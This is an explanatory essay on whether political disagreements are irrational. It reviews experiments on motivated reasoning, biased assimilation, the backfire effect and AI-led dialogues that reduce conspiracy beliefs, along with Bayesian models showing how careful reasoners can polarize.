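# Are People's Disagreements Usually Irrational? The Evidence from Cultural Cognition and Myside Bias

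## What would make a disagreement irrational

Motivated reasoning is processing evidence in a way shaped by a wish to reach a particular conclusion, usually without being aware of it. Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 that the understanding, once it has settled on an opinion, draws everything else in to support it. Psychologists have studied motivated reasoning since the mid-twentieth century, and political scientists and legal scholars have since used it to explain why citizens disagree about factual matters such as climate change and gun violence. In a typical experiment, people with opposing opinions judge the same piece of evidence, and each side rates it more highly when it supports their view. Many readers of this research conclude that people mostly disagree because they believe what they want to believe. Critics answer that people who were honestly trying to get things right would often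 behave the same way. Settling this dispute requires deciding what counts as irrational, as well as running experiments.

### Six sources of disagreement

Suppose that Ruth and Owen disagree about whether laws that let citizens carry concealed handguns reduce violent crime. Ruth thinks they do and Owen thinks they do not. Any of the following could separate them, alone or in combination:

- They have different information. Ruth has read about a state where crime fell after such a law passed, and Owen about a state where it rose.
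- They trust different sources. Both know of both cases, but Ruth relies on a criminologist who vouches for one and Owen on a newspaper that has picked it apart.
- They have different prior beliefs. A prior belief is how probable a person thought a claim was before seeing the new evidence, and Ruth thought this claim likely long before the latest study came out.
- They have different values. Ruth regards carrying a weapon as a right, while Owen would dislike armed strangers on his bus even if robberies fell.
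- One of them has slipped: misread a table, taken a number of crimes for a rate, or stopped at the headline.
- One of them wants the claim to be true, or false, and the wish has affected how he or she handled the evidence.

Slips and wishful handling of evidence are failures of reasoning, but the other causes of disagreement aren't necessarily. Someone who has seen only one of two studies and believes it has done nothing wrong. People also have to rely on others, because most citizens lack both the evidence on complex policy questions and the training to understand it, as Williams (2023) points out in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*.

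A difference in values is not a disagreement about crime, although it can easily be mistaken for one in an argument over the law. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan (2016) insists on separating the two. Whether concealed-carry laws raise or lower the homicide rate is an empirical question, and values cannot answer it. Kahan thinks we need to explain why Americans fight so hard over questions of this kind. They disagree more intensely about whether humans are warming the planet than about whether progressive taxation is just.

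One item on the list can also be the hidden cause of another. Ruth may know only one of the two cases because she stops reading whatever annoys her, so that her lack of information results from a wish. Or she may choose her sources because they have proved reliable before. Williams, who ultimately defends the motivational account of partisan belief, concedes that a preference for like-minded sources fits both explanations.

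### Motivated reasoning, myside bias and cultural cognition

Psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) gives the standard modern account of how people's wishes affect their handling of evidence. It distinguishes an accuracy motive, which is the desire to reach the right answer whatever it is, from a directional motive, which is the desire to reach a particular answer. Kunda proposed that both motives influence which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person uses to think about a problem.

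Her evidence on accuracy came mostly from experiments that raised the stakes of a wrong judgment without making any one conclusion more attractive. People who expected to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions, used ethnic stereotypes less when they graded essays, and were less influenced by an initial number when they estimated probabilities. Wanting to be accurate did not always help. In one experiment, irrelevant details made people's predictions less extreme, and this effect was stronger when people expected to justify their predictions, apparently because they were thinking harder.

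Kunda argues that directional motives, or wishes to reach a particular conclusion, bias how people search their memories. A student who wants to believe in her academic future may recall more of her successes than her failures, and then build a theory about why her personality suits her to study. She does not notice that she would have recalled different memories if she had wanted to believe something else. Kunda borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this condition. Popular summaries tend to omit the limit she set on it, which is that people try to construct a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and often accept the unwelcome conclusion when they can't.

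Kunda knew the main objection, which critics had been raising since the 1970s. A person may reject a conclusion because it seems improbable given their other beliefs, not because they want it to be false. One of her own studies tried to separate the two explanations. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who drank little, but only when the article described the risk as serious. Among men, consumption made no difference. If prior beliefs had produced the result, men who drank a lot of caffeine should have doubted the article as well. This argument assumes that men and women start out with the same beliefs about caffeine, and a woman who has drunk coffee for years without harm arguably has some evidence that a man lacks. Still, the pattern closely matches which readers had a personal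 stake in the claim.

Myside bias is a broader notion. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) defines it as evaluating evidence, generating evidence and testing hypotheses in a manner biased toward one's own prior opinions and attitudes. This definition does not specify a cause. Owen could show myside bias because he wants to be right about handguns, or because he has good grounds for his opinion and therefore distrusts a study that contradicts it. A person can also reason from a wish without showing myside bias, as when a man who believes he is seriously ill seizes on every sign that he is not.

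According to the cultural cognition thesis, such patterns arise because people form beliefs about disputed facts that fit the values of their social groups. Kahan, its best-known advocate, proposes that people credit or dismiss evidence to keep their standing in a group, a mechanism called identity-protective cognition. Part of his case is that opinions come in bundles. For example, an American's view on concealed handguns helps predict their view on climate, although the evidence on the two issues is unrelated. Bundling shows that group membership matters, but not that people are motivated to protect their standing, because members of a group also share newspapers, friends and authorities. Williams calls the step from bundled beliefs to motivated ones "too quick".

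Kahan distinguishes his mechanism from confirmation bias, which he defines as crediting evidence according to how well it fits what one already believes. He argues that group loyalty comes first and produces both the existing belief and the response to new evidence, so a correlation between the two doesn't necessarily mean that the belief caused the response. The accounts make different predictions about unfamiliar subjects. Most people have no opinion about the risks of nanotechnology to confirm, but Kahan cites experiments in which information about it still divided people along political lines. General beliefs about industry and technology might also explain part of that division.

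### Bayes' rule and the weight of evidence

To call any of this biased, one needs a picture of unbiased reasoning. Researchers on both sides usually take it from Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that describes how a belief should change when evidence arrives. In its simplest form it runs:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are another way of writing a probability. For example, odds of 2 to 1 in favour of a claim mean a probability of two thirds. The prior odds express a person's belief before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds express it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and it measures how much weight the evidence deserves. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't help decide whether the claim is true, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it.

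Suppose Ruth puts the odds that concealed-carry laws reduce crime at 2 to 1 in favour, a probability of 67 percent, and Owen puts them at 0.1 to 1, or 9 percent. Both then read a study whose result is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Each should multiply their odds by 3, which takes Ruth to 6 to 1, or 86 percent, and Owen to 0.3 to 1, or 23 percent. Both have then given the study the correct weight, yet the gap between them has grown from 58 percentage points to 63. Kahan uses figures like these to show that a widening gap between two groups does not prove that either is biased.

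Suppose instead that Owen dislikes the result and for that reason treats the study as worthless. He multiplies his odds by 1 and stays at 9 percent. A pollster who asked whether the laws reduce crime would hear "no" from either Owen and could not tell them apart. But after three independent studies of the same strength, the fair-minded Owen has odds of 2.7 to 1 and thinks the laws probably work, while the biased Owen is still at 9 percent.

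The standard test of bias is therefore whether the weight a person gives to evidence depends on whether they welcome its conclusion. In *"Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm" (PMRP)*, an undated essay on method, Kahan explains why weaker tests fail. People who keep their opinion after reading contrary evidence may have given it full weight but started with a view too strong for it to reverse. They may also have taken the same evidence into account years ago, in which case it deserves no further weight. His preferred experiment gives everyone the same piece of evidence, varies only which side it appears to support, and compares how the two sides rate it.

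Even this test leaves something open, because Bayes' rule requires people to multiply by the likelihood ratio but doesn't specify how to arrive at it. A study with a very surprising result is more likely to contain a mistake than one with an expected result, so a reader might mark it down even with no preference about the result. Rational models of disagreement start from this point. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, describe two rival standards in the literature. The first allows people with well-founded opinions to scrutinise contrary evidence harder, while the second requires people to judge a study's quality without regard to what it found. The first standard is only as good as the opinions people start with, as Hutmacher and colleagues also note, and people may have acquired those opinions by trusting the wrong sources.

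The two explanations are especially hard to distinguish in politics, because partisans generally believe what they want to be true. A report that flatters a Democrat's party both pleases her and matches her expectations. Little and Nunnari (2025) argue in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that the debate has been so hard to resolve because rational and motivated learning look alike. They try to tell the two apart by using the order in which people learn facts. A Bayesian should end up with the same belief whichever of two facts comes first, but if learning one fact gives a person a motive to resist the other, the order may matter.

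### Epistemic and practical irrationality

People also use the word "irrational" for both epistemic irrationality, which is forming beliefs that don't fit one's evidence, and practical irrationality, which is acting against one's own interests. A person can be irrational in either way without the other. If Owen's friends would drop him for doubting gun control, and his single vote will never decide the law, a badly supported belief may serve him well. Kahan (2016) defends identity-protective cognition as practically rational for the individual on roughly these grounds in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*. Conversely, somebody who spent every evening for a year checking crime statistics might reach a well-supported opinion but neglect their family to do it.

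The question of whether people's disagreements are usually irrational is about epistemic irrationality, and the social benefits of holding a belief do not make it better supported. Williams stresses that epistemic irrationality includes more than motivated reasoning, since people routinely fall short of Bayes' rule because they are hurried or use rough rules of thumb. He thinks people's motives matter more than whether they reason as perfect Bayesians. Better information and arguments should bring citizens closer together if they reason clumsily but want the truth, but are less likely to do so if they are defending a side.

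### Existence, size and prevalence

Whether disagreements are usually irrational depends on whether the bias exists, how large it is where it occurs, and what share of actual disagreement it explains. Each of these questions takes different evidence to answer.

An experiment can show that some disagreement is irrational without showing how much of it is. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, describes one by Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026). The researchers gave more than 600 Americans a bogus personality test and told them that the result placed them on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, but actually assigned them at random. The participants then judged whether various statements were true, including that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. They accepted statements that flattered their own team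 more readily than those that flattered the other. Because the teams were random, members of one should have known no more about Spain than members of the other, so an allegiance formed minutes earlier explains the result better than a difference in knowledge does.

That is strong evidence that the bias exists, because random assignment removes differences in information, trust and prior belief between the teams. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show how much those differences matter outside the laboratory. To find that out, researchers would have to study real disagreements.

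A bias can be real but trivial, so its size has to be measured too. If Owen gives the study a weight of 2.5 where it deserved 3, he ends at 20 percent instead of 23, a difference nobody arguing with him would notice. But if he made the same error with ten independent studies of that strength, all pointing the same way, his odds would end up about six times too low. A slight bias in reading each piece of evidence could therefore, over years, account for much of the disagreement between two people. A severe bias confined to a few famous controversies would not explain most disagreements, including those between colleagues or spouses, which would still come from differences in information and experience.

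## The death penalty experiment and the search for a backfire effect

In the best-known experiment on this bias, the Stanford psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, they predicted that the two groups would end up further apart. They thought that people with strong opinions accept confirming evidence at face value and look for flaws in the rest, so each side can be encouraged by findings that, taken together, favour neither.

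Mixed evidence makes a good test because Bayes' rule gives a simple answer. Suppose that one study's result is three times as probable if the death penalty deters murder as if it does not, and that the other's is three times as probable if it does not. The likelihood ratios are 3 and 1/3, which multiply to 1, so readers who give both studies their full weight should end with the odds they started with. A supporter who partly dismisses the unwelcome study, treating its ratio as 2/3, instead doubles her odds that the death penalty deters murder. An opponent who treats the other study's ratio as 1.5 halves his, so the same evidence moves the two readers in opposite directions.

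### The Stanford experiment

Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 undergraduates in class and picked 48 with firm and consistent views, 24 for the death penalty and 24 against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding the opposite. One study compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted it. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a general preference for one method could not explain why the two sides preferred different studies.

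For each study, the students first read a card that gave only the result and rated how much it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about the study's method and critics' objections. Finally, they rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote a short explanation, and rated the change in their views again.

Supporters rated the quality of the study that found a deterrent effect at 1.5 on average and the other at −1.6. Opponents rated both negatively, at −2.1 and −0.3 respectively. Ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern, with supporters favoring the first study by 3.2 points and opponents favoring the second by 2.2. Psychologists use the term biased assimilation for rating evidence as better when it agrees with one's opinion.

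By the end, students who supported the death penalty also reported that their views had shifted 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents reported a shift of 1.7 points further against it. Their reported beliefs about deterrence moved apart by similar amounts. This second finding is belief polarization, in which two groups move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Later research has treated the two findings very differently, although people often cite them as one.

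Even in the original data, polarization did not appear immediately. After reading only a study's result, both groups said they had moved towards it. Opponents shifted 0.4 points in favour of the death penalty when they learned that it deterred murder, and supporters shifted 0.7 points against it when they learned that it did not. The groups diverged only after reading the details and criticisms, when supporters reported that the study against deterrence had left them 0.7 points more in favour of the death penalty. Every study came with criticisms, which readers could use to dismiss whichever one they disliked.

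### An exact replication and two objections

The political scientists Guess and Coppock (*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, 2018) repeated this experiment exactly as part of a larger one. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In 2014, 118 of them (50 supporters and 68 opponents of the death penalty) read the same mixed pair of studies, with updated dates and graphs.

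The pattern of ratings was almost the same as in 1979. Supporters rated the quality of the pro-deterrence study 3.2 points higher than the other study, compared with 3.1 in 1979, and opponents rated it 2.8 points lower, compared with 1.8. Participants also reported that their views had moved apart, by 2.6 points in one direction and 3.1 in the other, which was more than the students had reported. Guess and Coppock suspect that this increase has something to do with the online sliders people used to answer. The results show that biased assimilation was not limited to one group of students in the 1970s. It is not necessarily a fault, though, since someone with good reason to believe in deterrence also has some reason to suspect a study that finds none.

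Guess and Coppock accept the original data, but in the online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* they raise two objections to the conclusion that the evidence pushed people's opinions further apart. One is that the Stanford experiment had no control condition. Every student read a mixed pair of studies, and nobody read two inconclusive studies, two on the same side, or none. The experiment therefore cannot show what the students would have thought without the mixed evidence. Perhaps anyone who spends time thinking and writing about the death penalty becomes surer of their opinion. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, offered data supporting a similar explanation.

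The other objection is that Lord and colleagues asked students to report how their own beliefs had changed, instead of comparing their beliefs before and after the experiment. A committed supporter asked how two studies changed her mind may simply indicate which side she is on. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation, along with polarization in the changes people *reported*. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after has found polarization. That is a little too strong for individuals, because Kuhn and Lao, whose replication Guess and Coppock include in this group, called genuine polarization "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence.

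In the larger experiment, some participants read two inconclusive studies instead of the mixed pair, which gave a comparison that the original lacked. If mixed evidence polarizes people, supporters who read it should believe in deterrence more than supporters who read the inconclusive studies, and opponents who read it should believe in deterrence less than their counterparts. Guess and Coppock estimate that the mixed evidence instead made both supporters and opponents believe in deterrence slightly more, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, although only the opponents' shift is clearly distinguishable from chance. Participants read and wrote about the death penalty whichever studies they were given, so the comparison also removes the effect of merely thinking about it.

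### Gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty

Guess and Coppock mainly asked whether people shown evidence against their opinion come to hold that opinion more strongly, an effect they call backlash. In each of three experiments, they randomly assigned people to receive different information and then compared the groups.

The first experiment was about gun control. A survey firm recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, about ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. One group saw graphs in which states with stricter gun laws had fewer gun deaths and assaults, another saw graphs in which those states had more, and a third saw no graphs. Guess and Coppock attributed both sets of graphs to the same fictitious article.

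The second experiment used videos about the minimum wage. Most of the 1,169 participants watched two persuasive videos, either both for an increase, both against, or one of each. The speakers included Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, and Antony Davies, an economics professor. A smaller group watched two dull videos about the requirements of state wage laws. Everyone then said whether they favoured an increase and what the minimum wage should be.

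The third was the enlarged death penalty experiment, which had 686 participants according to a later correction note, *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. Each participant read one of six pairs of studies, ranging from two that found a deterrent effect to two that found the death penalty increased crime.

The table gives the main estimates, adjusted for participants' characteristics and earlier opinions where Guess and Coppock had measured them. "For" and "against" refer to gun control, a higher minimum wage and the death penalty.

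| Outcome | Group | Effect of information for | Effect of information against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for stricter gun laws, in percentage points | Opponents | +2 | −3 |
| | Supporters | +1 | −7 |
| Preferred minimum wage | Opponents | +$0.60 | −$0.70 |
| | Supporters | +$1.40 | −$1.70 |
| Belief that the death penalty reduces crime, on a seven-point scale, per study read | Opponents | +0.31 | −0.20 |
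| | Supporters | +0.12 | −0.36 |

All of these estimates are in the direction of the information, though several of the smaller ones could be due to chance. Across all outcomes and groups in the main analysis, 23 of 24 estimates were in that direction. The exception was a tiny effect on an index of several gun policies, which hardly changed in any group. Among people who thought gun control unimportant, information against it seemed to raise support on this index. This is surprising because most theories predict backlash among those who care most, and the result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

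A second pattern in the table is hard to reconcile with a strong bias. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both moved further in response to the study that went against their view, and supporters moved about three times as far. Supporters of gun control barely reacted to evidence on their side, but their support fell seven points when the evidence went against them. Even perfectly even-handed readers would show some of this asymmetry, so it doesn't establish that people are biased *against* their own opinions. Someone who already gives the top answer on a scale cannot go any higher. The study that took Ruth from 67 percent to 86 raised her by 19 points, but an equally strong study on the other side would have lowered her by 27 points, to 40 percent.

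In the death penalty experiment, supporters and opponents changed their factual beliefs by similar amounts, but supporters changed their policy views more. Replacing two studies against deterrence with two in favour raised belief in deterrence by about one point in both groups, while support for the death penalty rose by 0.68 points among supporters and only 0.23 among opponents. Many people oppose executions on moral grounds and may still do so after learning that executions prevent some murders, so the smaller change among opponents isn't necessarily resistance to the evidence.

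The evidence against backlash has gaps. An experiment can estimate only average effects, because nobody can observe what the same person would have thought without the information, and an average can hide a few people whose opinions moved against the information. Guess and Coppock looked for such people with a machine-learning method that estimates an effect for each participant from characteristics such as age and party. Some of these estimates did point towards backlash, more often for information against a policy than for information in favour, but none was clearly different from zero. In the minimum wage experiment, opinions were also more spread out among people who had seen one pair of opposing videos than among those who had watched the dull ones. Backlash could cause that, but so could some people moving further than others in the same direction.

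### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

Between the Stanford experiment and these ones, a more dramatic claim had become popular, that people who read a correction of a false belief can come to hold the belief more strongly. This is called a backfire effect. It goes further than polarization after mixed evidence, since a correction gives people nothing new in favour of their view. The idea comes largely from Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). They tested it on undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest.

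In the autumn of 2005, 130 students read a mock news story about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq. For some of them, the story also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded. Among conservatives who did not read this correction, 32 percent agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived. Among conservatives who did read it, 64 percent agreed. Among the other students, as expected, agreement was lower with the correction (13 percent) than without it (22 percent).

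Nyhan and Reifler proposed that people silently argue against unwelcome information and may end up with more arguments for their own side than they had before. They doubted that distrust of the press alone could explain the result, since a reader who distrusts a correction should ignore it and keep the same view. But the study included only 33 conservatives, split between two versions of the story, so the apparent doubling depended on the answers of a handful of students. The statement they judged was also complicated. A conservative who had always believed in the weapons, and then read that nobody could find them, might well conclude that Saddam Hussein had hidden them.

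The following spring, Nyhan and Reifler ran the Iraq experiment again with a simpler story and a simpler question. This time, conservatives who read the correction became *less* likely to believe Iraq had the weapons. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that conservatives might by then have cared less about the war, or that the new wording had been harder to argue with. In the same round, they found a second backfire, on Bush's claim that his tax cuts had increased government revenue. Agreement among conservatives was 36 percent without a correction and 67 percent with one. Correcting the false claim that Bush had banned stem cell research neither persuaded liberals nor backfired among them.

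Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale. In an early draft covering 8,100 people and 36 issues, they reported one backfire, on Iraqi weapons, which disappeared when they used simpler wording, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2016). In the finished paper, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2016), they tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people in five experiments and found no correction that backfired, although they had deliberately chosen polarized issues where one would expect it. Ideology made only a small difference to how well corrections worked. They significantly improved beliefs on 85 percent of issues among liberals, 96 percent among moderates and 83 percent among conservatives, according to *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks.

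Swire and colleagues (2017), in *Processing political misinformation*, also found no backfire in two experiments. In both, people's belief in false claims stayed lower after an explanation than it had been before. The most persistent exception concerns vaccines. Guess and Coppock cite a 2014 experiment by Nyhan, Reifler and others in which correcting a vaccine myth made people who were already wary of vaccines less willing to vaccinate, and a second experiment with the same result. But both results concern what people intended to do, and someone can accept that one fear is groundless and still dislike the idea of the injection.

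Nyhan has since changed his mind about how much the original experiments showed. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) calls such effects "extremely rare in practice" and complains that journalists treated two results out of five as a general law. He still thinks the bias exists. In three of the five original experiments, the correction worked best on the people who welcomed it, and later research has found many cases of partisans accepting an uncomfortable fact but blaming somebody else for it.

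Nyhan thinks false beliefs can last for more ordinary reasons. The effects of a correction often fade, while politicians and sympathetic media keep repeating the claim. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level. Many corrections also don't reach the people who saw the false claim. Before the 2016 US election, only 3 percent of people who read an untrustworthy website's article that fact-checkers had examined also read the fact-check. Some of this may still be motivated, since people can choose what to read, but avoiding a correction is different from reading one and believing the false claim more strongly as a result.

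Coppock develops these findings in the book *Persuasion in Parallel*, which combines original persuasion experiments, replications and reanalyses. Coppock argues that people on opposite sides of an issue usually respond to the same information by moving in the same direction, and by roughly similar amounts. This helps explain how people can be open to evidence and still disagree for decades. If Ruth and Owen both move five points towards the same conclusion, they remain as far apart as before, and a pollster who measured only the gap might think neither had responded to the evidence.

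### Conversations with an AI system

In most of these experiments, everyone in a group read the same text, which may not have addressed a particular person's reasons for holding the belief. A conversation can address those reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, talk with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and the evidence that convinced them, and rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100. The model then argued against the theory over three rounds, responding to each person's evidence. A control group talked to the same model about something unrelated.

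Confidence in the theories fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged all but one true. The drop in confidence counts against the view that people believe conspiracy theories because they need to, since about eight minutes of argument should not weaken a belief that meets a need. Perhaps many believers had never met anyone who knew enough about their theory to answer them. But most participants still leaned towards believing their theory afterwards, and they had volunteered for a survey in which no friend or political rival was watching.

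### Moving in the right direction and moving far enough

People who change their minds when someone argues with them are responsive to evidence, but they may still give it the wrong weight. Suppose Owen dislikes the result of the concealed-carry study and treats its likelihood ratio as 1.8 instead of 3. The study should move him from 9 percent to 23 percent, but it moves him only to 15 percent. An experimenter looking for backlash would conclude that he responded properly, because he moved toward the evidence. To catch the error, the experimenter would have to know how much the study should have moved him, and there is no agreed answer for an invented study about gun laws or executions.

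Responding to evidence does not guarantee accuracy either. The gun control experiment used two sets of graphs with opposite findings, and Guess and Coppock made up both. Supporters of stricter laws who changed their minds after seeing the unfavourable graphs may have been quite reasonable, given what they saw, but they were responding to a study that did not exist.

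## How careful reasoners can read the same evidence differently

How much weight a study deserves depends on how reliable it is, which readers seldom know in advance. They have to judge its quality and the truth of its conclusion together, and what they already believe about the conclusion bears on both judgments.

### A study that may be unreliable

Suppose Ruth is 90 percent sure that the death penalty deters murder, while Owen puts the probability at 10 percent. Both hear of a new study by researchers they know nothing about, and each gives it a 50 percent chance of being reliable. A reliable study reports the truth 90 percent of the time, and an unreliable one does so half the time. The new study finds that the death penalty does not deter murder.

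We can work out what each person should conclude by imagining 1,000 cases, divided in proportion to that person's beliefs, and keeping only those in which the study finds no deterrent effect.

| Situation | Ruth: all cases | Ruth: study finds no effect | Owen: all cases | Owen: study finds no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty deters, study reliable | 450 | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Penalty deters, study unreliable | 450 | 225 | 50 | 25 |
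| Penalty does not deter, study reliable | 50 | 45 | 450 | 405 |
| Penalty does not deter, study unreliable | 50 | 25 | 450 | 225 |
| Total | 1,000 | 340 | 1,000 | 660 |

The study is reliable in 90 of Ruth's 340 remaining cases, so her trust in it falls from 50 percent to 26 percent. The penalty deters murder in 270 of those cases, so her belief in deterrence falls from 90 percent to 79 percent. The study is reliable in 410 of Owen's 660 remaining cases, so his trust in it rises to 62 percent. His belief in deterrence falls from 10 percent to 4.5 percent.

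An experimenter who asked the two readers to rate the study would find biased assimilation, much as in the 1979 ratings. Yet neither reader wanted a particular answer, and both shifted their beliefs in the direction of the evidence and gave it the same weight. Each thought the finding 30 percent probable if the death penalty deters murder and 70 percent probable if it does not, which is a likelihood ratio of 3 to 7 against deterrence. A reader's rating of a study's quality is therefore a poor measure of how much weight the reader gave it.

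Suppose that a second, independent study finds that the penalty does deter murder. The two likelihood ratios cancel, and Ruth returns to exactly 90 percent. She now gives the welcome study a 60 percent chance of being reliable and the unwelcome one 21 percent. The later replications that measured attitudes before and after found roughly the same pattern of lopsided ratings and little or no polarization.

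A small mistake can turn this into polarization. Suppose Ruth's opinion lowers her trust in the unwelcome study to 26 percent and raises her trust in the welcome one to 62, and she then weighs the evidence as if these figures were independent facts about the studies. This counts her opinion twice, so she ends at 95 percent instead of 90. Owen, making the same mistake, ends at 5. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, point out that Lord and colleagues thought it reasonable to doubt a study because its result was surprising, but objected to using the doubted evidence to strengthen the belief that had caused the doubt. That objection holds in this example, but not in every case.

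### When evidence can drive people apart

When only a single question is at issue, careful reasoners cannot move in opposite directions if they use Bayes' rule and agree on how probable the evidence is under each possible answer. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff (2011) prove this in *Polarization and Ambiguity* for any quantity with a finite number of possible values, such as the size of a budget deficit. They define polarization as the person with the higher estimate moving up and the person with the lower estimate moving down, where "moving up" means that probability shifts towards higher values across the whole range.

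With two possible values, the theorem holds because both people multiply their odds by the same number, which raises both their odds if it is above 1 and lowers them if it is below 1. With more values, a person's beliefs can shift upwards as a whole only if the evidence is at least as probable under the highest value as under the lowest, and downwards only if the reverse is true. The theorem allows the gap between two people to widen, as it did when Ruth and Owen read the concealed-carry study, but only if both move in the same direction. Baliga and colleagues' own explanation of polarization drops Bayes' rule and assumes that people dislike not knowing the probabilities.

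Careful reasoners can read the same evidence differently when they are also uncertain about a second question. Suppose a town hires more police officers, and a year later its recorded burglaries have gone up. Ruth and Owen both started out 50 percent sure that extra officers reduce burglary. But Ruth is 80 percent sure that the records mainly reflect how many burglaries the police find out about, while Owen is 80 percent sure that they mainly reflect how many take place.

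They agree about everything else. If the records reflect what the police find out, a rise has a probability of 60 percent if the new officers are effective and 30 percent if they aren't. If the records reflect actual burglaries, the figures are the other way round. Averaging over both possibilities, Ruth gives a rise a probability of 54 percent if the officers are effective and 36 percent if they aren't, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. For Owen the figures are reversed. Ruth's confidence that the officers are effective therefore goes up to 60 percent, and Owen's goes down to 40. When they hear that the same thing has happened in a second town, Ruth moves to 68 percent and Owen to 32.

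Both reasoners have followed Bayes' rule throughout, but more figures of this kind will never bring them to agree. The predictions are exactly the same whether the officers are effective and the records show what the police discover, or the officers are useless and the records show actual burglaries. To settle the matter, they would need a different sort of evidence, such as a survey asking households whether anyone had broken in.

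Jern and fellow psychologists give a simpler example. Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes the opposite. Jern and colleagues also showed that the same evidence can move people's beliefs in opposite directions only if some other factor affects the evidence without acting through the claim in dispute. In randomly generated computer simulations of such situations, people with different starting beliefs moved apart in 5 to 12 percent of cases.

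They also built a model of the Stanford experiment. Alice is 80 percent sure that the death penalty deters murder but thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that most experts agree with her. Bob is equally sure that it doesn't and equally doubtful that most experts agree with him. If the expert consensus is right, a study reaches the correct answer 90 percent of the time. If it is wrong, the researchers' own biases interfere, and a study is correct only half the time. Two studies with opposite findings are therefore more probable if the experts are wrong (25 percent) than if they are right (9 percent). So Alice and Bob both conclude that the experts are probably mistaken. Since each thought the experts were on the other side, Alice's confidence in deterrence rises to 88 percent and Bob's falls from 20 to 12. The mathematics is sound, but the explanation works only if both sides believe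 that most experts disagree with them, and nobody asked the Stanford students whether they did.

An example with two people also doesn't explain why those who believe in the death penalty, or in more police, should be the same people whose other beliefs turn mixed evidence in their favour. If the two beliefs were unrelated, as many pairs of people would move closer together as further apart, and an experiment would find no polarization overall. A believer in motivated reasoning would say that people adopt whatever second belief protects the first.

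Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, offer a different one. They discuss a 1991 experiment by Plous, in which supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence read about a false alarm that had put American forces on a higher state of readiness for three minutes. Supporters became more confident that deterrence was safe, and opponents became less so. The incident should reassure people who think safeguards matter most and worry people who think the original failure matters more. Most participants already knew about this false alarm. Those who cared most about safeguards would have been reassured by such incidents before and so become supporters, while the rest would have become opponents. Another report of the same kind then strengthens each group's view. The burglary example works the same way, since the first town's figures put Ruth and Owen on opposite sides and the second town's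 moved their views further apart.

Unlike a general bias towards one's own side, this account predicts that mixed evidence should polarize a population only if it resembles the evidence on which people based their opinions. For example, supporters and opponents of deterrence should not move systematically apart if they read a psychological experiment suggesting that leaders weigh risks well and a brain study suggesting that leaders panic. Benoît and Dubra find some support for their predictions in earlier experiments, but the shifts in their worked example are small. After a mixed report on murder rates, one person goes from 50.1 percent to 53.0 and another from 47.9 to 46.2.

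Until recently, models of this kind needed a background question on which people did not themselves polarize. Danenberg (2026), in *Bayesian Polarization*, shows that people can move apart on every question at once. Suppose a liberal gives a probability of 3/8 to liberal policies being best on both the economy and immigration, 1/8 to conservative policies being best on both, and 1/4 to each of the two mixed combinations. She then learns that the same side is right on both issues, but not which side. This rules out the mixed combinations, so her confidence in the liberal answer rises from 62.5 percent to 75 percent on each issue. A conservative with the opposite starting beliefs who learns the same thing moves just as far the other way. But Danenberg also proves that the two people's beliefs about whole combinations of policies cannot diverge in the strong sense that Baliga and colleagues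 define, so evidence that real partisans had diverged this way would be hard to explain as rational learning.

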